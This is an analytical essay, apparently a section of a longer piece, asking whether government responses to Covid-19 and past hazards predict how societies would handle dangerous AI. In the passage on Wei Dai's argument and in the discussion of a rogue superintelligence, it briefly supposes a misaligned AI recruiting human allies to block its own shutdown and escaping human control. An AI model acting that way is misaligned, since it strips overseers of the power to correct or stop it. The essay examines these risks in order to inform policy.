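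The FDA then changed course quickly. From 29 February it let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for authorisation, and 245 had done so by 11 May. It was even more permissive with antibody tests, which detect past infection. By the end of April, 164 commercial ones were on sale under this policy, and some were bad enough that the FDA had to intervene again. The FDA's original caution had a purpose, but it lasted too long.

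The evidence for the second charge is mixed. The governor of Massachusetts, Charlie Baker, said that 3 million masks ordered by his state were "confiscated in the port" in New York, according to WUKY (2020), a Kentucky radio station. New England Public Media (2020) reported that he later used a football team's jet to fetch 1.2 million masks from China. Colorado's governor said that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had taken ventilators his state was about to buy. Snopes' *Is Trump Admin Seizing COVID-19 Protective Equipment from States?* cites a newspaper report in which health officials in seven states made similar complaints. Duckworth (2020), a US senator, wrote to FEMA quoting the head of the federal veterans' hospitals, who said that 5 million masks on their way to him had "disappeared". FEMA later gave the hospitals 500,000 masks, according to Salon (2020).

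FEMA denied all this, so Soares's second charge is disputed, though credible. Gaynor and Polowczyk (2020), in *Federal Government's Procurement and Distribution Strategies in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, told the Senate that the agency did not seize equipment from states or divert orders to the national stockpile. But they also described the government's power under the Defense Production Act to give its own orders a priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill them ahead of ordinary ones. This could have delayed a state's order even if nobody seized its equipment. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 43 contracts and agreements, initially worth about $3.9 billion, in which agencies used such ratings or paid to expand production. Priority ratings might explain the missing ventilators, but they are a less natural explanation for masks that had already reached a port.

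The third charge is accurate for the early weeks. On 29 February 2020 the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, urged the public to stop buying masks, saying that they would not protect ordinary people and that health workers needed them. The CDC began recommending cloth face coverings for the public on 3 April. Saving scarce masks for hospitals was sensible, but Adams's two reasons were hard to reconcile, since a mask that protects a nurse should also give a shopper some protection.

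### What delay cost and what vaccines saved

The American government reversed its policies on testing and masks within weeks, but a few weeks matter a great deal in an epidemic. If infections double every three and a half days, an outbreak grows fourfold in one week and 256-fold in four.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, tried to measure the harm done by such a delay. Its November 2025 report on political decisions described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a "lost month". The national lockdown began on 23 March. According to modelling cited in the report, starting it a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48 percent of those in the first wave. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but even half as many deaths would be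 a terrible result of a one-week delay. The inquiry also thought that earlier and milder measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

The response was much better on vaccines. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on about 11 January 2020, and the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. The American government, which had bungled testing in February, helped by paying for hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

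Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. Watson and colleagues, at Imperial College London, estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year. Using different assumptions about how many people would otherwise have died, Ioannidis and colleagues put the total at about 2.5 million between 2020 and 2024, which would still be a large achievement.

General incompetence does not easily explain how one government could do so badly and so well in the same year. Yudkowsky's theory offers an explanation, because the people who developed vaccines stood to gain from succeeding. Companies could earn billions of dollars, scientists could become famous, and governments mainly had to pay. If this is right, the outcome for AI depends on whether anyone can make a fortune by making a superhuman system safe. Developers profit from making an AI obedient enough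 to sell, but they have less to gain from preventing a disaster that would happen only after the AI became powerful.

The vaccines also arrived after countries had recorded about 1.5 million deaths. People had time to find a remedy because the virus killed only a small share of those it infected. The success is therefore more encouraging to someone who expects the first AI disasters to be survivable than to someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks the first serious failure would kill everyone.

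### A comparison with a gradual rise of AI

Many people hope that AI will become powerful gradually, so that institutions have time to adapt. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines such a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argues that a slow takeoff would not necessarily be safer than a fast one. A slow takeoff should let people learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She thinks the pandemic offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

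Krakovna notes that governments had already faced SARS, a related coronavirus, in 2003. Some learned useful lessons, but these did not work as well against a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Methods that work on early AI systems might similarly fail on a more general one. Governments were also slow to apply what they learned during the pandemic itself. In a later comment, she pointed out that the UK delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", though early lockdowns were by then known to work much better. Canada and the UK later banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading in both countries.

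Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and prepare tests while Covid-19 spread in China, but most did not. Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, yet most governments had not stocked up on medical supplies. Krakovna finds this troubling because the precautions were cheap and the danger was familiar. The danger from AI is less tangible, and experts still disagree about whether it exists.

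Consensus also came late, with people still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to risk looking foolish. Krakovna expects the same with AI, because people who dismiss a danger tend to sound prudent, while those who call for early action seem to be panicking. She suggests that if household robots were common, some people would dismiss the danger by pointing out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world.

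She concluded that a slow takeoff may be little safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. But she called her post fairly speculative and said that the response to Covid-19 had changed her view of AI risk only slightly. She later found some grounds for hope, because governments generally seemed to react faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Practice on small AI disasters might similarly prepare institutions for larger ones, if the larger ones resemble them.

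One reader objected that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly in a world that had been paying it no attention. In a slow takeoff, the reader argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna answered that what governments did in 2020 resembles how they would respond to an AI that becomes powerful over months, while their failure to prepare in the preceding years is a better guide to a slow takeoff. This distinction is useful because governments had ample time to prepare before 2020.

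### Years instead of weeks

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, agreed that the world had handled Covid-19 worse than it could have, but doubted that much could be inferred from this about AI. One of his arguments was that the pandemic had created many new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as AI systems grew more powerful. Other readers replied that the worst failures involved problems people already understood, and that some countries had done well with the same information. Shah conceded that this weakened his argument, but he kept the others.

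One of these concerned time. Most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but Shah expected a slow takeoff to leave several years for the important decisions. He admitted that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that makes governments hurry. The two months he counted began when the virus was already spreading. If governments act on AI only once they see an emergency, they may make little use of the years before it.

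Shah also argued that people can prevent a misaligned AI by not deploying it, whereas they cannot stop new diseases from appearing and can only limit the harm. The fair comparison would therefore be with efforts before 2020 to prevent pandemics, and he was not sure that these had been inadequate, given what people knew then. Krakovna replied that governments could have reduced contact with wild animals and tightened safety in laboratories. Shah agreed that such measures would make pandemics rarer but thought some would still occur. His distinction is sound, but AI is harder to prevent in one respect, because companies expect to make a great deal of money from releasing more powerful systems, whereas hardly anyone profits from releasing a virus.

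His boldest claim was that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. On that basis alone, he put the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80 percent, and probably below 50. This estimate contradicts the claim that doom is nearly certain, at least for a slow takeoff, without assuming that alignment is easy.

The pandemic gives Shah's claim some support. In the spring of 2020 governments across the world closed schools and businesses, and world output fell by about 3 percent that year. Few people in 2019 would have predicted that so many governments would accept such losses so quickly. But most acted only after people had begun to die, and they lifted the restrictions when the danger seemed to have passed. To stop a superhuman AI, they would have to act before it killed anyone and keep the restrictions in place until researchers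 solved alignment, or indefinitely if it could not be solved.

### The spread between countries

Countries had very different results. The World Health Organization estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. This measure avoids some of the undercounting in official Covid-19 totals.

| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000 people per year, 2020–21 |
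|---|---|
| Peru | 437 |
| United States | 140 |
| United Kingdom | 109 |
| Australia and New Zealand | Below zero |

A figure below zero means fewer people died than in normal times, probably because border closures and distancing also reduced the spread of influenza. These figures depend on wealth and age as well as policy, but the United States, Britain and Australia are all rich, and their figures differ widely.

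One participant in an online discussion about AI risk used this variation to argue against fatalism. Besides Taiwan, he named Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland as countries that did mostly sensible things at first. He estimated that a good early response was between one and two standard deviations better than the typical one. If response quality follows a bell curve, between one country in six and one in 44 would do at least that well. He concluded that a bad response was not inevitable.

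A critic replied that this helps only if the causes of success will also be present for AI. Experience of SARS seems to have helped several Asian governments, but no country has experience of a rogue superhuman AI. He also thought Covid-19 was the easier problem. People can picture how an infection spreads, good masks and closed borders cost little compared with anything likely to stop a dangerous AI, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. If the typical government handled Covid-19 badly, it will probably handle AI worse.

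The first participant accepted that experience of SARS would be irrelevant, but listed four other things that had mattered: a well-informed adviser in place when politicians began to panic, technical capacity, public trust in institutions, and a government able to do many things at once. He thought the first two could be better for AI than for Covid-19. He also denied that the pandemic was easy to understand, since many officials did not grasp exponential growth even after a year. Governments might also take AI more seriously because, unlike the virus, it could threaten their own power.

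Australia and New Zealand also benefited from being islands, which has no parallel in AI. Czechia had no such advantage, and after its good start it had one of the highest death rates in Europe. Other participants argued over whether Australia's long restrictions had done more harm than good. That question is reasonable for Covid-19, which threatened a small share of the population, but matters less for a danger that might kill everyone. Czechia's reversal is more relevant to AI, because a halt would have to last for years, through changes of government and public opinion.

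*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, which looks back on the whole pandemic, draws a different lesson from the same record. It recommends forecasting the median outcome and giving less weight to both the best and the worst. On this view, a worldwide ban on AGI and extinction are both unlikely, and people will probably muddle through with partial solutions. A commenter asked what happens if humanity dies in the median outcome. This is a fair objection, since most people survived a middling response to Covid-19 only because the virus was not very deadly. Forecasters may learn from the pandemic what a middling response looks like, but whether one would be enough depends on the technical premise.

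### When the danger becomes a party issue

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, thought Krakovna was too optimistic. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that a dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" to help it block an effective response. He thought that making institutions competent enough to cope would therefore require large reforms of democratic politics. He reasoned that political dysfunction is a well-known problem, and that the many people already working on it would have found and applied any easy remedy. Dai therefore expected a poor outcome, without Krakovna'squalification that institutions might improve.

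His reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's claim that inadequate systems contain no "free energy" for reformers, and events during the pandemic partly support it. In the United States, masks and vaccines became signs of party loyalty, and by late 2021 Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to be vaccinated. An AI would not need to recruit allies, because businesses that depend on it and people who have grown attached to it would have their own reasons to oppose a shutdown.

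But a divided public can still act. Most American adults got vaccinated despite the quarrel, and most governments imposed their first restrictions before opinion had split firmly along party lines. Politicisation is a greater threat to measures that must last. A party that opposes an AI treaty may need to win only one election to withdraw from it. Dai's argument is therefore stronger against plans that depend on a halt lasting for decades than against an emergency measure that a government could carry out in weeks.

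### When one careless developer is enough

New Zealand's caution about Covid-19 protected New Zealanders, whatever other governments did. The same caution about AI would not protect a country if a developer elsewhere built a misaligned superintelligence, so each country's safety would depend on every other country being cautious too.

This makes the variation between countries much less reassuring. Suppose three governments must all respond well to prevent disaster, and each has a one in six chance of doing so, the more generous end of the range above. If their responses were independent, all three would succeed one time in 216. But the participant who gave the range said a typical government responds to a new crisis by copying others. Even if the other two always copied the first, the chance of failure would still be five in six.

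Vaccines show how one success can protect people in other countries. A German company designed the first Covid-19 vaccine that Britain authorised, and people in countries that had handled the pandemic badly benefited as much as anyone. A good alignment method could spread in the same way if it were cheap and easy to copy. But one developer who refused the method because it slowed their system down could endanger everyone, whereas a person who refuses a vaccine mainly endangers themselves and those around them.

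A capable government might also protect other countries by restraining AI developers there. No country could have stopped the virus from spreading in all the others, but the countries that make advanced chips could limit who can build a powerful AI. If a few governments can do this, their response matters more than the typical one. The pandemic gives little reason to be confident in them, because the United States, which would have to be among them, was one of the worst performers among rich countries.

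## Did governments learn from the pandemic?

Covid-19 should have persuaded governments to prevent the next disaster, if any disaster could. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, cites estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths worldwide. In early 2021 Soares urged members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, to do everything they could to get governments to handle biological risks sensibly, as practice for AI. By 2022 he thought their efforts had achieved "approximately nothing", and he concluded that governments would probably fail to act on a warning shot from AI too.

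Soares's main example was the failure to ban gain-of-function research after Covid-19. Supporters of this research hope to predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines in advance, while critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. Soares thought the research should be one of the easiest dangers to remove. Governments often fund it, so they could stop much of it by withholding the money, and he believed its only backers were about half a dozen researchers who found it interesting and possibly helpful. He expected governments to find AI much harder to restrain, because it has a whole industry behind it and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

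The argument has a gap, because nobody has established that research played any part in Covid-19. If the virus spread naturally from animals, a government could learn a great deal from the pandemic without finding a new reason to ban dangerous research. Soares partly allowed for this. He accepted that specialists might prefer other reforms to a ban, and he complained that governments were neglecting useful work such as investing in vaccine infrastructure. A fair test of whether governments learned should therefore cover preparation for outbreaks as well as dangerous research.

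### Reasons for hope that Soares considered

Soares discussed two ways someone could accept his evidence and still expect governments to help with AI. One is to think that AI needs only modest government action. For example, officials might only have to avoid breaking up a company that was about to solve alignment, or keep authoritarian states from building AGI first. Soares said he did not really understand this view, and it has little appeal for anyone who thinks alignment is very hard.

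His other suggestion was that governments listen to senior people. Effective altruists had begun working on pandemic policy only a few years earlier, and few officials knew them. If the next crisis came in 20 years, he argued, they would have better jobs and more influence. Soares had some sympathy with this idea but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. He wrote that anyone counting on a warning shot had to explain why such people would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

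One commenter added that a warning shot might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in the law. This could give safety researchers a couple of extra years, but only if all the leading companies slowed down.

### American rules on dangerous research

Soares had good evidence for his pessimism in 2022. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was cut before Congress passed what was left of the plan as the Inflation Reduction Act. According to one commenter, supporters of the funding had enough contacts in the administration to get it onto the agenda but lacked the power to protect it from competing interests.

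American policy on gain-of-function research has since changed a great deal. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against dangerous forms of such research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, responded with a notice quoted on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. NIH said it would end support for this work in "countries of concern" and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready.

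The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, but they took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research with a substantial risk of making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The government had paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 but lifted the pause three years later.

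Scientists disagree about whether the new policy is wise. Wain-Hobson welcomed it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, noting that it rules out resurrecting the 1918 influenza virus. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the policy's definitions are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

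Much of the policy had not yet taken effect in autumn 2026. Agencies had until 18 October to set up a single independent review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. Research institutions had until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

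Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the earlier suspension kept all projects flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the new system was ready. Some of them can then resume if the review body finds that they do not meet the definition of dangerous research, so the permanent policy will be more permissive for those projects than the temporary one.

Enforcement will depend heavily on researchers' honesty, because they must first judge whether their own projects are dangerous. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. Offenders can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, which is a serious penalty for scientists who depend on grants.

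The policy's largest gap is privately funded research. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute, and they "strongly" encourage, but do not require, laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar checks. The case is therefore limited as evidence about AI, because the government restrained virologists by withholding funding. The leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so restraining them would take the kind of law that the United States has not passed for virology.

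Rules on mail-order DNA are a closer parallel to the AI case because they apply to private suppliers, which check orders to stop anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen. Under a new federal standard, due on 13 October 2026, suppliers were to recognise dangerous sequences by their function, even when the sequences do not resemble anything on a government list. But *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that officials had still not issued the promised guidance. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH has given researchers until July 2027 to start buying DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national policy, and older screening rules apply until then.

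### Weaker preparation for the next outbreak

The Trump administration restricted dangerous research but cut other protections against pandemics. In January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO collects reports of outbreaks worldwide, so leaving it makes it harder for American officials to spot a new disease early. In August 2025 the federal health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines. The first Covid-19 vaccine that Britain authorised used mRNA technology.

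NIH also reduced its work with foreign scientists. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that the agency awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year with a foreign component in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 38 percent fewer in 2025 and 2026. Many of these grants had nothing to do with infectious disease. NIH did have a real problem to fix. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received NIH money, refused to cooperate with its American partner after the pandemic, so investigators could not retrieve records that might have helped establish where the virus came from. But GAO had already recommended improvements in 2023, and NIH had acted on them. The Economist judges that the later changes weakened oversight of grant spending.

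Bhattacharya, who designed the changes to foreign grants, is a prominent supporter of the theory that the virus escaped from the Wuhan laboratory. He said he wanted to ensure that "a Wuhan situation never happens again". America's National Intelligence Council has concluded, with low confidence, that a natural origin is more likely. The pandemic did influence American policy, but the lesson officials drew depended on a disputed account of its cause.

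This somewhat supports the idea that influence comes with seniority. Bhattacharya took charge of NIH in April 2025, and a policy he favoured followed. But seniority is just as useful to officials who want to cancel vaccine projects. A later president could reverse the funding ban without Congress, since it is not a statute.

### An agreement without a ban

Soares's test required worldwide coordination, and on that point the record supports him. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted a Pandemic Agreement after the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations. The agreement does not ban gain-of-function research. Member countries left one of the hardest bargains to a separate annex, under which countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and in return receive a share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. The agreement bound no country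 when it was adopted, because it could not open for signature until the Assembly had adopted the annex, and it would take effect only after 60 countries had ratified it.

Chatham House finds that important parts of the agreement are missing or non-binding, including commitments on fair access to vaccines and on long-term funding. The U.S. Government encourages other countries to end dangerous gain-of-function research, however it is funded, but this does not bind them as a treaty would.

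Soares's test was a worldwide ban, and governments had failed it by late 2026. But his complaint that advocates could achieve "approximately nothing" is harder to defend now that one of the largest funders of the research has stopped paying for it. In 2022 a commenter asked Soares whether he would think better of warning shots if governments restricted the research within a year. The American order came two and a half years after the question and more than five years after the pandemic began. A response that takes five years could matter if superhuman AI arrives decades after a warning shot, but it would be too late if superhuman AI arrives within three or four years.

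### Was it a fair test?

Several people who replied to Soares in 2022 thought he was reading too much into a single case. One suggested that he had expected governments to be rational and quick, then called them hopeless when they were not. This commenter thought how a government responds depends on factors such as whether the danger affects decision-makers personally, whether they already have a workable response, and whether there is a good political story to tell.

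A commenter who had worked on British policy during the pandemic had found it easy to influence and was disappointed that so few people were trying. The commenter also asked what the "valiant effort" Soares described had involved, since nobody had listed any campaigns or policy papers. If hardly anyone made a serious attempt, the lack of results shows little about how governments would respond to one.

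Another commenter, who worked on reforming institutions, said that activists normally expect a major reform to take 6 to 10 years, with many failures along the way. An eight-year, $100 million campaign had recently helped to win the right to negotiate drug prices for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Soares was judging the response to the pandemic after only two years, which is early on that timescale. The American policy of July 2026 came in the seventh year, roughly when the commenter's estimate would predict.

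Bensinger replied that because AGI is so much harder than anything governments have handled, anyone relying on them needs evidence that advocates can make at least one government perform better than any government ever has. Covid-19 was plausibly the best chance anyone would get to test this before AGI. Bensinger thought the advocates had failed to get even a response as good as the one to the Y2K bug. He still thought small improvements might help, but he preferred plans that did not depend on governments behaving sensibly.

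But if survival requires only a response as good as the best governments have managed before, advocates don't need to achieve anything unprecedented. The pandemic also tested one young movement with few senior members. The restrictions of 2025 came after an election put different people in charge, so the movement's record may be a poor guide to what governments will do.

### When a shock leads to lasting reform

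Chatham House compared the pandemic with two earlier crises to learn when a shock leads to lasting reform. The 2007–08 financial crisis wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets. Governments responded with stricter rules for banks and a new international body, the Financial Stability Board, which is still important almost 20 years later. The crisis hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks already had the staff and powers to act.

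The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led to more limited changes. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles such attacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to lead. During the pandemic, governments argued about the origin of the virus, blamed one another and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not compel them to cooperate.

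Chatham House concludes from these cases that reform is most likely when people agree on what went wrong, someone has the authority to act, suitable institutions exist, and the main participants all stand to gain. The opportunity is also brief, since attention soon moves elsewhere. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when researchers choose the explanations after seeing the results. But the conclusions are plausible, and they give a more specific reason for pessimism than general incompetence does, since an AI accident might hurt one country much more than its rivals and experts might disagree about its cause.

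American policy on gain-of-function research doesn't fit this account well. Chatham House thinks crises are less productive when people can blame particular culprits, but officials who blamed a Chinese laboratory were among those who pushed hardest for the new restrictions. Blame may make a national rule easier to pass and an international one harder to negotiate. That would be a problem for AI if every country with a capable developer had to exercise restraint.

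The kind of event matters too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that a useful warning must come early enough to act on, make a strong impression, happen suddenly, and be surprising enough to change people's minds. A series of accidents, each only slightly worse than the last, might not be sudden or surprising enough because people would get used to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and give people a chance to stop it, so any disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. The public could reasonably doubt that such a disaster revealed anything about superintelligence. Yet the United States restricted gain-of-function research without proof that the research had caused the pandemic, so a government that is already worried may act on an ambiguous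 event.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that survivable AI accidents now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, partly because AI systems have uneven abilities and progress may be gradual. It also warns that almost nobody is planning how to use such an event. The financial crisis suggests that planning could make a large difference to how well governments use a warning shot, since regulators then relied on institutions and expertise they already had. For AI, Chatham House recommends strengthening government safety institutes and negotiating emergency arrangements in advance.

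## How have societies handled other dangerous technologies and hazards?

Covid-19 is only one test of how societies handle danger. Optimists cite problems that governments dealt with, such as the hole in the ozone layer, while pessimists cite problems that governments neglected for decades, such as leaded petrol. Either side can make history seem to support its view by choosing its own examples.

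The ten cases in the table all meet three conditions, whichever side of the argument they support. Someone credibly warned of serious harm to many people, people able to act heard the warning, and preventing the harm meant spending money or giving up something useful. The cases are not a random sample, so the share of successes among them can't be used to estimate the chance of success with AI. Comparing them is more useful for finding out what makes success likely.

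| Danger | Cost of acting, and who bore it | How visible the harm was | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | Moderate; manufacturers and their customers | A measurable hole over Antarctica | Nearly every country | Production almost ended, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Y2K date bug | Hundreds of billions of dollars; owners of computers | Predictable, with a fixed date | Nobody, since each owner could act alone | Few serious failures |
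| Poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons | About $400 million a year at first; American taxpayers | Easy to imagine | The United States and four former Soviet states | Three of the four gave up their weapons |
| Asteroid impacts | Small; mostly American taxpayers | Rare, but well understood | One country could do most of the work | NASA found nearly all the largest asteroids, but missed its target for smaller ones |
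| Human cloning | Small; a few scientists and would-be parents | Cloned animals often died or had defects | Every country with skilled laboratories | No confirmed case |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Small so far; some biologists | Theoretical | Every country with skilled laboratories | Nobody has made one, but there is no binding global ban |
| Leaded petrol | Moderate; fuel and car companies, and drivers | Obvious in poisoned workers, hidden in the public | Each country could act alone | A worldwide end to sales took almost a century |
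| Climate change | Very large; producers and users of fossil fuels | Gradual and delayed | All the large economies | Emissions are far higher than in 1992 |
| Soviet biological weapons | A possible military advantage; the Soviet state | Secret | Soviet leaders, who had already signed a ban | They expanded the programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Military power; states that had or wanted them | Obvious after 1945 | Every state able to build them | Nine armed states, several near misses, no use in war since 1945 |

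### Successes, and what they cost

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations eventually ratified. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

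The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, is the best evidence that the whole world can restrain a profitable technology. But only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell the substitutes. Cheating could also be detected by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

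A commenter who disputed Soares's pessimism about governments gave four examples of sensible or at least strong action, including the responses to the September 11 attacks and to Y2K. Y2K was a fault in programs that stored the year as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Common estimates put the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion. Computer owners were willing to pay because a failure would have hurt their own businesses, and they had an exact deadline. Some of the money was probably wasted, since countries that spent much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems.

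The commenter also cited the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons from 1991. It helped to deactivate more than 7,000 nuclear warheads, and by the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the warheads on their territory. The governments involved were short of money, which made the American offer attractive. However, Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013.

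Asteroid tracking ran behind schedule even though it cost little and faced no organised opposition. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, a warning that harmed nobody. Four years later NASA took on the goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within a decade, and it succeeded a few years late. Congress also asked it to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half.

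Y2K, the Nunn-Lugar programme and asteroid tracking show that governments and companies can prepare for a danger they have not yet experienced, though most governments failed to do so before Covid-19. They are much weaker evidence that governments could stop companies from building superhuman AI, because none of them required anyone to give up a profitable technology.

### Slow harm and secret cheating

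Leaded petrol is evidence against optimism because countries were slow to ban it even though each could have done so alone. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery. At a government conference the next year, some doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Manufacturers suspended sales, but resumed them after an official committee found no good grounds for a ban. For the next four decades the industry funded most of the research on whether lead was safe. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The United Nations estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

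The long delay fits Yudkowsky's account of inadequacy. A few companies earned the profits and controlled most of the information, while the harm was spread across millions of people, most of whom didn't know they were being poisoned. The eventual success fits an observation from the pandemic that people can correct a slow mistake if it leaves most of them alive.

Climate change adds a coordination problem, since a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 percent. Still, the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent in the 2010s, and projections of warming by 2100 are lower than before the 2015 Paris Agreement. This progress came largely from making alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper, and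 much less from persuading people to accept sacrifices.

One participant in an online discussion argued that climate change was an easy problem, because countries could have kept building nuclear power stations and adopted electric cars. He concluded that humanity tends to suffer at least 10 to 100 times more damage from large risks than necessary. If the best possible response to AI would still lose 1 percent of the future's value, he reasoned, the actual response might lose 10 to 100 percent. Another participant objected that nobody can measure what a perfect response would have achieved. The multiplier is therefore a guess, and although it is a pessimistic one, the low end of the resulting range is a 10 percent loss, far below near-certain doom.

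The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, so other governments had suspicions but little proof. An AI treaty without a way to check compliance could fail the same way.

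### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to build them and have accepted inspections. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Governments showed this restraint even though nuclear weapons offer great military power, so this record is harder to dismiss than the Y2K repairs.

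Luck and individual judgement probably helped prevent a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

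How reassuring this record is about AI depends on how many failures a society can survive. About 95 percent of countries have no nuclear weapons, which is an impressive rate of restraint, but the same rate would be inadequate if every country able to build a misaligned superintelligence had to refrain. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* makes a similar point about nuclear power. Someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so halving the number would do about half as much good as abolishing them, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

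### Valuable technologies that societies declined

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies can refuse even very useful technologies. She listed several that people had greatly slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She also cited a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Some people still doubt that societies can refuse a technology that is useful enough. Cosmos Institute quotes a statement of this view, that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now.

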